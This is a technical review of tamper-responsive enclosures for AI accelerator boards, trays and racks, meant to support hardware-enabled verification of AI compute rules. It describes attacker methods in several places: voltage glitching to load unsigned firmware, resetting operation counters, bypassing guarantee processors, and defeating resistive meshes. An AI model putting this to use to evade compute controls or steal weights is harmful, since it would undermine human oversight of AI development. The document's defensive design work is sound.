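# Tamper-responsive enclosures for high-power AI accelerator boards and racks

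## What a tamper-responsive enclosure does and what AI hardware it must hold

A tamper-responsive enclosure is a sealed housing for electronics that detects a break-in as it happens and responds automatically, usually by erasing secret keys and other sensitive data (zeroization). Some designs also disable the chips inside, either reversibly or permanently. Banks and governments have used such enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic modules, small devices that store keys and compute with them. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed putting accelerators, the processors built for AI computation, in similar enclosures. Other parties could then trust usage reports from the chips and, in stricter versions, trust that the chips will operate within agreed rules.

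### What physical access gives an attacker

Computer security usually protects a machine's owner from outsiders. With rules on the use of AI chips, however, the party bound by the rules also has the best physical access to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason protection against tampering needs new work. The paper surveys mechanisms by which a chip could report how much computation a training run used, prove its approximate location, or stop working without a valid digital licence. All of these depend on secrets, counters or checks inside hardware that the user can take to a laboratory.

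An attacker with physical access to an unprotected accelerator can try to read the data in it, including the weights (learned parameters) of a valuable model. The private key that a chip uses to sign reports on its own use may be more valuable, because anyone who copies it can sign false reports that look genuine. An attacker can also try to defeat the limits on a chip's use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of resetting a counter that limits how many operations a chip may perform. It also notes that a well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make some chips accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. The equipment for such work is becoming easier to get. O'Gara and colleagues note falling prices for scanning electron microscopes, which image a chip's structure, and for focused ion beams, which can alter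 it.

Chip makers already sell a partial defence called confidential computing, which encrypts data while a processor is working on it and gives a remote party signed proof of which software the machine loaded. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that on Blackwell it covers data copied between the CPU and the accelerator, the channel that carries commands, and the links between accelerators. They measured throughput losses of about 1 to 3 per cent when a well-configured system runs a finished model, and 10 to 13 per cent when eight accelerators train one. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 accelerators, according to its June 2026 datasheet.

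This protection fails against physical attack. Asad and Grunseid list a person with physical access among those the encryption should keep out, but they tested only speed. Petrie and Aarne observed in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering, nor does it claim this in the Vera Rubin datasheet. Academic groups showed during 2025 that an attacker holding a server could defeat commercial confidential computing through the memory bus, which Intel and AMD exclude from their products' threat models. Even with better encryption, an owner could leave the feature off and run other software, so confidential computing can support a claim about a workload but cannot make anyone follow a rule.

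### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which has two parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small, auditable chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world, observes the data and instructions that pass, and signs statements about them. For example, it could certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Its owner, or a group as large as a quorum of states, could also load rules for it to enforce. The second part is a secure enclosure around both processors. Without it, an owner could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit. When the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and it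 can optionally disable the accelerator permanently.

Rival states may want proof that the other side is keeping an agreement on AI development, but neither wants foreign inspectors reading its code, and there is no third party that both trust. The proposal would instead use an open-source device that everyone can audit. The design separates the enclosure's tamper circuitry from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuitry remotely, because a rival who could do so could wreck a data centre from abroad.

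Petrie and Aarne set out requirements for judging an enclosure. It should work with existing cooling, fit common racks, rarely raise a false alarm and leave the hardware about as reliable as before. Their rough guess at a tolerable cost is 1 to 2 per cent of the total in typical scenarios, 5 per cent where regulation demands it and 20 per cent where there is high-level political backing. They also want enclosures deployed by 2027, in time for this decade's large data-centre construction programmes, so they prefer parts that a third party could add to existing accelerators over features that need a new chip design.

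### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

Tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response are distinct properties. Tamper resistance makes an attack more expensive; O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term for measures that make an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. Tamper evidence leaves signs that an inspector can later find quickly and cheaply, but it does not stop an attack. Detection is a live measurement, by electrical, optical or radio sensors, that changes when someone breaches the boundary, the closed surface that the enclosure monitors. Response is the action that the designer has set detection to trigger. A trip is the moment when detection triggers the response.

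Detection and response are worth distinguishing because either can fail while the other works. Even a perfect sensor can't trigger erasure if the attacker cuts the mains first and the enclosure has no battery, and a fast, thorough erasing circuit won't run if the sensors miss the drill. The response need not be drastic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, with staff investigating any unit that stops sending it. They also describe a hybrid in which the device derives its key from random physical variations in the enclosure wall (a physically unclonable function, or PUF). Damage to the wall then destroys the key, with no need for a live sensor or battery.

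An enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering is much easier to build than one that responds to it. It probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with seals and cameras. Petrie and Aarne therefore put a tamper-evident enclosure first in their development plan, estimating 2 to 10 person-years of work to adapt existing methods, and treat a highly secure tamper-responsive enclosure as a possible separate project. Whether a tamper-evident enclosure is enough depends on the attacker.

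### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary will spend money on an attack but must not be caught, while an overt adversary does not mind being noticed. O'Gara and colleagues take this distinction from Aarne and others, who also describe a milder category of attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery. A company under domestic regulation is normally covert, and the risk of whistleblowers means it can involve only a few trusted employees, although Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen staff worked on the software that cheated emissions tests. A state that has signed a treaty and wants to appear compliant is also covert, but may have hundreds of specialists.

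Tamper evidence can be enough to check past use against covert adversaries, because an inspector can examine a random sample of enclosures. If an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of a large fleet, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered unit (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Relying on this figure assumes that the inspector recognises tampering on sight, which is optimistic because attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. It also assumes that no units are missing. Petrie and Aarne expect a careful cheat to tamper with only a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost, so the inspector also has to count missing units.

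To make a commitment about future use binding, by contrast, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can disable the rule that limits it. Suppose a state agrees to a five-year limit on the size of its training runs, with the limit built into its chips, and openly renounces the agreement in the third year. The other parties would learn nothing new from broken seals, and the state could remove the guarantee processors and keep using all its accelerators. This is the main argument for tamper response over tamper evidence, but response is much harder to engineer. Petrie and Aarne envisage a state that breaks an agreement openly, puts thousands of technical experts to work on finding a flaw, and then sets up a routine process to exploit it on one machine after another.

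Theft of secrets does not fit this division well. A spy who wants model weights may need to open only one enclosure, and the same sample of 300 units from a fleet of 100,000 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Even if inspectors were certain to find the opened enclosure, they could not recall the stolen file. The enclosure therefore needs to respond to tampering by erasing keys and data at once, even though the thief is covert.

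The tamper response must be strong enough to make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. This matters more for some purposes than for others. An attacker who wants to escape a licensing rule may have to repeat the work on thousands or millions of accelerators, so an enclosure that takes a lot of skilled labour to open each time could still protect the rule. An enclosure that guards a single copy of a valuable model lacks this protection, because the attacker has to open only one.

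### The hardware inside the boundary

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA's product page describes as in full production, is a reasonable example of what an enclosure would have to hold at the end of 2026. Its main component is the Rubin accelerator, which combines processing silicon and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in one package. This memory holds the model's weights and working data, so any useful boundary has to include it. NVIDIA calls a unit of two accelerators and one CPU a Superchip.

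Two of these units go into a tray, a flat server that slides into the rack. According to GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from one of the server makers, each tray has eight network ports of 800 gigabits per second and two of 400, a management port, two USB ports, five drive bays and, at the rear, four connectors for NVLink, the high-speed links between accelerators. The tray's walls must also let electrical power in and liquid coolant in and out. Inside, a manifold distributes the coolant to cold plates, metal blocks with liquid channels that press against the chips and carry off their heat. Because the tray has no fans, an enclosure does not need openings for moving air, but an attacker might use the openings for the other components, power and coolant.

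The rack is a cabinet 2.3 metres high, 1.2 metres deep and 60 centimetres wide. It holds 18 compute trays and nine trays of NVLink switches, connected by four cable cartridges. Each accelerator can exchange 3 terabytes of data per second with the others over these links, according to NVIDIA's product page (the June datasheet had 3.6), compared with 0.45 terabytes per second over the network that leaves the rack. If an enclosure surrounds anything smaller than the rack, the system's heaviest traffic crosses its boundary, and the designer has to encrypt that traffic or accept that it is exposed.

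Four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each supply a busbar, a thick copper conductor that runs at 54 volts and can carry 5,000 amperes. Because the voltage is low, the current is high, so a lot of metal has to enter every tray. The four accelerators in one tray together draw well over 100 amperes, not counting the CPUs.

### Power per chip and per rack

NVIDIA uses 227 kilowatts as the thermal design power of a Vera Rubin rack with its accelerators at their highest setting. This figure is for planning power and cooling, and NVIDIA cautions that it does not predict what a given workload will draw. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling equipment for the same 227 kilowatts, and GIGABYTE allows up to 240. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes its other Rubin design, which uses more conventional servers. A standard rack holds eight of them, each with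 eight accelerators, for a total of about 225 kilowatts.

AMD, the main competitor, also fits 72 accelerators into 18 trays in its Helios rack, and ABI Research reports a reference design from AMD and Schneider Electric for racks of up to 246 kilowatts. Engineering samples of Helios are due in the second half of 2026, and mass production is due to start in the second quarter of 2027.

The figure for a single chip is less settled. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin accelerator in its June datasheet, but only in the small print of a performance comparison for a smaller, four-accelerator product. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the rating at 2,300 watts. Both figures fit the rack total, since 72 accelerators would draw about 130 kilowatts at the lower figure and 166 at the higher, leaving the rest for CPUs, switches,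 networking and losses. An enclosure designed today should probably allow for 2,300 watts per accelerator. The flexHEG report of April 2025 put the upper end of an accelerator's heat output at 1,200 watts, the rating of NVIDIA's B200, so even the lower estimate for Rubin is 50% higher.

Cryptographic modules produce too little heat to be a good guide to enclosing AI hardware. IBM's high-security coprocessors are plug-in cards for a server, and a card that takes all its power from a standard PCIe slot can draw no more than 75 watts. One Rubin accelerator gives off at least 24 times that limit, and a full rack about 3,000 times. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concentrates on even smaller devices, such as low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, and expect that adapting the defences to AI hardware may take substantial work. AI hardware also has a much larger surface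 to protect. A module's sensors cover a housing that fits in one hand, whereas the outer surface of an NVL72 rack is nearly ten square metres, with coolant, heavy copper and network cables all passing through it.

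## Choosing what to enclose: chip, board, tray or rack

What the designer encloses determines what an attacker can reach from outside, which connections need encryption and how early the manufacturer can seal the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosing a single chip, an accelerator board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack, and note that at the extreme the enclosure could be an entire data centre. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has one accelerator per chip, two per board, four per tray and 72 in total.

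### Four sizes of boundary

A chip-level boundary surrounds one accelerator package, including its memory. The packaging plant can close it before the chip reaches board makers, server makers and shippers. The wall is small, so there are fewer places for a flaw. Petrie and Aarne think an attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the logic inside. A breach exposes one accelerator. However, only the chip's manufacturer can realistically build such an enclosure, and the wall must not block heat flowing from the chip to its cold plate.

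The power supply is a weak point when the enclosure covers only the chip. Accelerator cores run at roughly one volt, and regulators on the board, right next to the chip, convert the supply to that voltage. A 2,300-watt accelerator therefore draws about 2,000 amperes through the underside of its package, from regulators that the attacker controls. A well-timed disturbance of the supply can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, so a chip-level design also needs circuits on the silicon that detect such disturbances.

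A board-level enclosure contains the regulators and, on a Vera Rubin board, the CPU. In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues start with an enclosure of about this size, which holds one AI chip, all its memory and a guarantee processor. They offer an enclosure shared by several chips as an alternative. Enclosing the CPU matters for systems that rely on confidential computing. On the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, a software library on the CPU encrypts data for the accelerator, so the CPU holds a copy of the key. A board maker can close the enclosure at the end of assembly. A third party could add one later, but would have to redesign it for each board's shape and connectors.

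A tray-level boundary also encloses the network cards, drives and coolant manifold. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy, especially if they match standard tray or rack dimensions, because they do not have to fit tightly around a particular accelerator. A tray is already a metal box with connectors in fixed positions, so a server maker or third party could line or replace its casing.

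The main complication is the NVLink switches, which sit in trays of their own. A switch that only forwards encrypted data needs no keys. But some switches also do arithmetic on the data, such as adding up results from many accelerators. They have to decrypt it first, so they need protection too. A Vera Rubin rack would then have 27 enclosures, one for each of its 18 compute trays and nine switch trays.

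A rack-level boundary encloses the switches and the links between accelerators, and it can surround existing hardware without changing the trays. However, it can't be closed until the trays are installed and cabled, so there is a long period before then when an attacker could tamper with the hardware or divert it. A rack also has more parts that can fail and need a repair visit, and one successful breach exposes all 72 accelerators.

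An attacker who wants computing power needs far fewer breaches when each enclosure holds more accelerators. Freeing 10,000 accelerators from a rule takes 10,000 breaches at chip level, 5,000 at board level, 2,500 at tray level and 139 at rack level. The effort per breach would also differ, in ways that are hard to estimate.

A thief who wants a model's weights cares how much memory each enclosure protects. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes. One Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a board has 576, so breaching either would yield only part of the model. A tray has 1,152 gigabytes and could hold a complete copy, unless the operator has spread the model over more trays.

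For a Vera Rubin rack, the four sizes compare as follows:

| Boundary | What is inside | What must cross the wall | When it can close | Adding it to existing hardware | Accelerators exposed per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Processing silicon and its memory | Power at about 1 V, all links to other chips, heat | At the packaging plant | Impractical | 1 |
| Board | Accelerators, regulators, CPU | Supply power, NVLink, links to network cards and drives, heat | At the board factory | Possible, with a new design for each board | 2 |
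| Tray | Boards, network cards, drives | 54 V power, NVLink, network cables, coolant | At the server factory | Practical if trays follow a standard | 4 |
| Rack | Trays, NVLink switches, busbar | Mains or 54 V power, network cables, coolant | After cabling, at the integrator or data centre | Easiest, since the trays stay as they are | 72 |

### Encrypting the data that crosses the wall

An enclosure does not protect a cable outside it. An attacker who taps the cable could read model weights in transit, and one who injects data could send the guarantee processor false messages. Data that crosses the boundary therefore needs encryption to hide it and authentication to show that it came from an approved sender and that nobody changed it on the way. A designer cannot assume that the data centre's network already provides both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*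 (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes treating the whole data centre as the boundary and tapping every outgoing link, notes that unencrypted traffic inside data centres is not unusual.

Encryption can also control which accelerators work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted links to verify which accelerators are in a cluster or to limit its size. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of approved recipients and sends it only to them. An unapproved accelerator might receive the data but could not read it.

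AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients, so in this scheme each sender uses one session key for all of them. An attacker who breaches an enclosure can therefore expose the accelerators inside and also get the session keys of every outside accelerator that was sending to them, then use those keys to read or forge the senders' traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting forgery by having each sender occasionally sign a digest of its past messages with a private key that the recipients do not have.

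AES-GCM is a common algorithm for such links. It turns a key and a number into a stream of random-looking bits, combines the stream with the data, and computes a short tag that reveals any change. Hardware can generate the stream before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. The number must never repeat, because using it twice could let an attacker work out the key.

Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would cost on an H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so the share of its capacity needed for encryption is:

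share = bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic on an H100 | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |
| NVLink, to other accelerators | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| PCIe, to the CPU and network | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |

The printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the stated result of 0.5 per cent is right for 128 GB/s. All three results are order-of-magnitude estimates of the computing power, energy or board space that encryption would take, and dedicated circuits might need less.

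The estimate is a reason to keep the busiest connections inside the enclosure. Leaving the memory outside would expose the traffic between it and the processor, which takes the most computation to encrypt. With the memory inside, NVLink traffic takes the most, and enclosing the whole rack removes the need to encrypt that too. NVLink traffic is heavier on newer hardware, with Rubin's links carrying up to 3.6 TB/s per accelerator, more than the H100's memory bandwidth. Encrypting it takes up to 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second, although this is a smaller share of the faster chip's computing capacity.

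Chip makers have already built in much of this encryption. On Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, it covers PCIe and NVLink. Asad and Grunseid's measurements show that part of the slowdown grows with the amount of traffic. Encryption reduced throughput by about 1.5 per cent when a model ran on four accelerators and about 3 per cent when it ran on eight. Training slowed more, and they attribute all of that slowdown to encrypted communication between accelerators. Encryption also raised the fixed time needed for the CPU to submit each task from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Some avoidable configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent of performance. Encryption also prevents the switches from copying data to several accelerators at once. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown from encrypting what leaves a rack is less certain.

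VentureBeat reported that the encryption on Vera Rubin covers every bus in the rack. A designer who chooses a board or tray boundary could use this encryption instead of adding separate encryption hardware, but the enclosure still has to protect the places where the chips decrypt the data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, requires both encryption of all data between accelerators that handle the most sensitive models and tamper protection for compute cores and memory where data is unencrypted.

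### Power and data openings

A rack that draws 120 kilowatts at about 50 volts needs about 2,400 amperes (120,000 ÷ 50). A Vera Rubin rack that draws 227 kilowatts at 54 volts needs about 4,200 amperes.

The size of the opening depends on where the boundary lies. The four accelerators in a Vera Rubin tray draw 130 to 170 amperes through the tray's busbar contacts. At rack level, the designer can put the power shelves inside the boundary, so only mains cables have to cross it. A 227-kilowatt load on a three-phase 415-volt supply, for example, draws about 316 amperes per phase, so the conductors can be much thinner than a 54-volt busbar.

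Any conductor that passes through a metal wall can carry radio-frequency signals in and out, which undoes some of the shielding. Fluctuations in the current can also reveal something about the work inside. A filter at the wall reduces both problems by passing power and blocking faster signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of ways to stop hidden communication from a monitored cluster, reports that suitable filters are available but typically let through signals in the kilohertz range. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning for the same reason.

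The openings also interrupt the sensors. A security mesh, the pattern of fine conductors that detects cutting or piercing, cannot continue through a solid copper bar. The designer has to bring the mesh close to the edge of the bar and make sure the gap leaves no straight path to anything sensitive. A tray's power and data connectors also separate when it slides out of the rack, so the connectors have to form part of the tray's wall and keep it closed when nothing is plugged in.

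Data cables are more numerous. Each Vera Rubin tray has ten high-speed network ports, so a rack-level enclosure has to let 180 such cables through, plus the slower management cables. Optical fibre suits this well because it does not conduct electricity and can pass through a narrow metal tube without acting as an aerial. NVLink runs over copper, however, so many conducting signal lines have to pass through the rear wall of a tray-level enclosure. Filtering these lines cannot help much because the data consists of very fast signals. The designer has to rely on shielded connectors to contain stray emissions and on encryption to protect the data.

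MIRI recommends routing cables, coolant and air through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, which should also obstruct a straight drill or probe. Metal coolant pipes need to be electrically connected to the wall so that they don't carry signals past it. Enclosures with such openings can still shield well. According to the survey, tests indicate that some existing enclosures designed to the US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 specification weaken radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues specify shielded racks of this standard for systems that process the most sensitive models. These racks keep signals in but need separate sensors to detect drilling.

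### Built-in and retrofitted enclosures

A chip-level enclosure depends on the manufacturer's design cycle. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding security hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, it would end between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms: 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years for them to spread widely enough.

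The purpose of the enclosure determines whether it matters how long older, unenclosed chips stay useful. A company that wants to protect its own model weights can move them to enclosed chips as soon as these go on sale. But enclosed chips can't enforce a treaty that limits everyone's training until the older chips are no longer useful, unless those chips are covered in some other way.

Retrofitting avoids much of this delay and can include accelerators that are already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that a retrofitted flexHEG system could be ready in two to four years if integration was straightforward. They suggest building the guarantee processor into a replacement for the network card, which carries data between servers. Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVIDIA's racks. The management module is even easier to replace, but it is off the main data path, so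 an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

A retrofit has weaknesses that a built-in enclosure avoids. An attacker may find added parts easier to separate from the accelerator, and may divert some accelerators before anyone encloses them. An enclosure also protects any hidden device planted before it was closed, so the installer needs to inspect the hardware immediately before closing the enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection, tamper detection and tests for counterfeit parts in the supply chain, and a retrofit programme could apply the same checks.

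Work on retrofits has begun. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes TamperSec as a company developing secure physical enclosures for AI hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate tamper-evident measures such as seals, special packaging and video surveillance as highly feasible within one to five years, but list the design of tamper-proof enclosures among the likely key difficulties for flexHEG.

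Another option is to spread the protection across the silicon. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for thousands of small security blocks on each chip, which would stop essential logic from working without a valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks would be spread across the chip's surface with no enclosure around them. A single enclosed guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but if it fails, the whole scheme fails.

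### A small enclosure inside a larger one

A designer can combine boundaries of different sizes. Petrie and Aarne argue for putting a chip-scale enclosure inside a larger one, because the outer wall makes it harder to reach the chip with tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats protection inside the chip as an addition to measures around it, such as a server enclosure.

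Nesting also lets designers protect the keys well before anyone has worked out how to enclose a kilowatt of heat. The inner enclosure can hold just the guarantee processor and its keys. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip. If power scales with computation, the processor would need about 6 watts, compared with 1,200 for the whole chip, which is well within the range of existing cryptographic modules. A processor that also had to encrypt network traffic at 800 gigabits per second would need more, but still far less than an accelerator.

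The outer enclosure is still needed because an attacker could leave the inner one intact and rewire the accelerator to bypass it. The outer enclosure has to cover the accelerator and all the wiring between it and the inner enclosure. It might only be tamper-evident at first, and a tamper-responsive version could replace it later. Once the outer enclosure has live sensors, they can also signal the inner enclosure early enough for the keys to be erased before the attacker gets near them.

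Two layers are much less useful if they share a weakness, such as the same sensor design or battery, because one discovery may defeat both. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require network links between sites to use two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers. The equivalent for nested enclosures would be different sensing methods and separate power. The designer also has to decide what each layer may do alone. If either layer can destroy the accelerator by itself, the rate of accelerator losses from false trips is roughly the sum of the two layers' false-trip rates.

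Further layers can surround the rack. MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks, with doors for maintenance, in a guarded building. It estimates that the materials for the whole defence, including sensors and jammers, would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price.

### Matching the boundary to the threat and the date

The choice depends first on the deployment date. Any enclosure that has to be in service before about 2028 must be a retrofit, because changing the leading chip designs would take a year even on the most optimistic estimate. A rule that has to cover nearly all frontier computing before the early 2030s will probably also need retrofits, because many older chips will still be in use.

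If the aim is to check past use by a covert adversary, a tamper-evident tray or rack is the sensible choice. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, like that used by nuclear inspectors, is the right standard for governance hardware in general. A rack-level boundary is better for older accelerators that cannot encrypt their NVLink traffic. For accelerators that can, trays are better because staff can open one for repair without disturbing the other 17 in the rack.

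Protecting weights from theft calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure around the board or tray, with native encryption turned on and a separate inner enclosure for the most important keys. The operator should also split each model across enough enclosures that none holds a complete copy. If the hardware lacks NVLink encryption, the enclosure has to surround the whole rack.

If a state may openly abandon a rule, enforcing it requires the smallest enclosure that can be ready by the deadline, because the state will try to repeat a successful attack on every machine it owns. Accelerators now entering design therefore need a chip-level enclosure inside a tray-level one. Those already in service need a tamper-responsive tray with a hardened guarantee processor inside, although the state could then free the same number of chips with only a quarter as many breaches as chip-level enclosures would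 require.

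## Detecting a breach with meshes, potting, switches and radio

The sensors on any boundary must turn a break-in into an electrical change distinguishable from ordinary noise. Switches detect movement of a lid, a security mesh detects damage to the wall, and radio detects changes in the enclosed space. The published tests used objects no larger than a single server or desktop computer, so judging what would work on a rack takes some arithmetic.

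### Switches and environmental sensors

A tamper switch is an electrical contact that a closed lid presses into position. Lifting the lid releases the contact, which opens or closes a circuit and causes a trip. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the security module behind Amazon's key-management service, which has a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers erasure of the keys. The module meets level 3 of the four physical security levels in FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules.

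Switches are cheap, use almost no power and suit a rack door as well as a small box. However, they detect only movement of the lid or door, not a hole drilled through the wall.

A light sensor can detect some openings that a switch misses. The inside of a sealed module is dark, and a photodiode passes more current when light falls on it. An attacker can work in the dark, so the sensor is only a supplement to other detection methods. In an AI server, the designer would also have to remove or cover the status lights and contain stray light from optical network parts.

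Temperature and voltage sensors protect the monitoring and erasing circuits. Memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power when they are very cold, so someone who chilled a module before opening it might recover its keys. A temperature sensor can trigger erasure before the memory gets that cold, and a voltage sensor can trigger it when the supply voltage leaves its normal range. IBM's 4767 coprocessor has both kinds of sensor as well as a mesh. On an AI board, this temperature sensor belongs beside the key memory, because the accelerators' temperature varies with their workload.

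### Resistive meshes in the IBM and Atalla modules

A resistive mesh is in effect a long, thin wire that winds back and forth across the wall. The monitoring circuit passes a small current through it. If a drill cuts the wire, the current stops. If something connects two neighbouring stretches of the wire, the current bypasses the length between them and the resistance falls. The circuit trips on either change.

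Track spacing determines the smallest hole that is certain to cut a track. In a single layer with tracks and gaps of equal width *w*, the hole has to be 3*w* across, because a smaller one could fall over a gap and remove only part of the track on each side. Adding a second layer whose tracks cover the gaps in the first reduces this to 2*w*.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examines two commercial modules with very different meshes. IBM's 4765, a plug-in card, has a flexible plastic envelope made by Gore, with conductive tracks printed on four layers. Two layers have diagonal tracks with gaps between them. The other two have zigzag tracks that are wider than the spaces between them, and the tracks on one layer cover the gaps in the other, so no gap goes through the whole sheet. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks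 are at most 0.3 mm apart.

The envelope wraps around the electronics on all sides, so it blocks a drill from any angle. Its layers separate easily when pulled, which breaks the tracks. The layout also varies between devices, so an attacker cannot simply take one apart and apply what they learn to another. Immler and colleagues say this type of protection was once widespread but has been discontinued. They also warn that specialised manufacturing can leave the buyer dependent on a single supplier, which would matter a great deal to a programme covering thousands of racks.

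The Atalla module from Hewlett-Packard (HP) is much simpler. Two rigid covers clamp the circuit board between them, and each contains a mesh with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. By the geometry above, a hole must be at least about 3 mm wide to be certain to cut a track. The mesh forms a single loop, so its layout cannot vary between devices. The covers also act as a tamper switch, because prying them apart relieves the pressure on the board and opens several contacts.

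HP obtained FIPS 140-2 certificates for the Atalla module at both level 3 and level 4, the highest level. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erases its keys outside a set temperature range. The IBM card is also certified at level 4, so the certified level is a poor guide to how fine a mesh is.

A resistive mesh also becomes less sensitive to short circuits as it gets larger. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, work through the case of an attacker who short-circuits a patch of 5 by 5 mm in a mesh of 100 by 100 mm. The resistance falls by the patch's share of the area:

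(5 × 5) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.25%

The circuit needs at least 9 bits of precision to measure this change. It also has to correct for temperature, for example by comparing neighbouring loops. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree Celsius, so warming the mesh by less than one degree would otherwise hide the short circuit.

### Potting

Potting makes a mesh harder to defeat, though it contains no sensor. The manufacturer fills the space around the electronics with resin, which hardens and sticks to the mesh. IBM uses an opaque resin that resists tools and solvents. The resin hides the mesh's tracks, and anyone who tries to remove it is likely to tear them.

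Resin also adds depth, and a few millimetres of it force an attacker to make a wider hole, which the mesh detects more reliably. Immler and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a very fine drill can cut to about 15 times its own diameter, so a 0.3 mm drill reaches at most 4.5 mm. The outer surface of their design is 7.4 mm above the circuit board, and they assume that an attacker would need a hole of at least 0.5 mm to do anything useful there.

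Potting suits a small module better than an accelerator, because resin conducts heat badly and makes repairs impractical. In an AI enclosure, potting makes more sense for the mesh panels, or for an inner enclosure that holds only the guarantee processor and its keys.

### Capacitive meshes

An attacker who can measure the resistance of a track may be able to substitute something with the same resistance. A capacitive mesh is harder to imitate. It has two layers of electrodes that cross each other with a thin insulator in between, and each crossing forms a tiny capacitor. The circuit applies an alternating voltage to an electrode in one layer and measures the current that arrives at an electrode in the other:

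current = 2π × frequency × voltage × capacitance

When a drill cuts an electrode, the part beyond the cut no longer contributes to the capacitance, so the current changes. The cover that Immler and colleagues built has grounded copper shields on both sides to keep out interference, and removing part of a shield also disturbs the measurement.

The circuit can measure such a mesh in two ways. An absolute measurement gives the capacitance between one pair of electrodes, about 50 picofarads in this cover. A differential measurement drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite voltages, which cancels the capacitance they have in common and leaves only the difference between them. This difference comes from random variations in manufacturing, such as the roughness of the copper. It is up to about 130 femtofarads, less than 0.3 per cent of the absolute capacitance.

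### Batteries or a key in the wall

A mesh cannot detect anything while its monitoring circuit is off. IBM and HP therefore keep the circuit running from the factory to the end of the module's life, using batteries when the machine has no mains power. The Atalla module uses ten. The keys are in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, so the circuit can erase them at once. However, a flat battery also destroys the keys, and batteries make storage and shipping harder.

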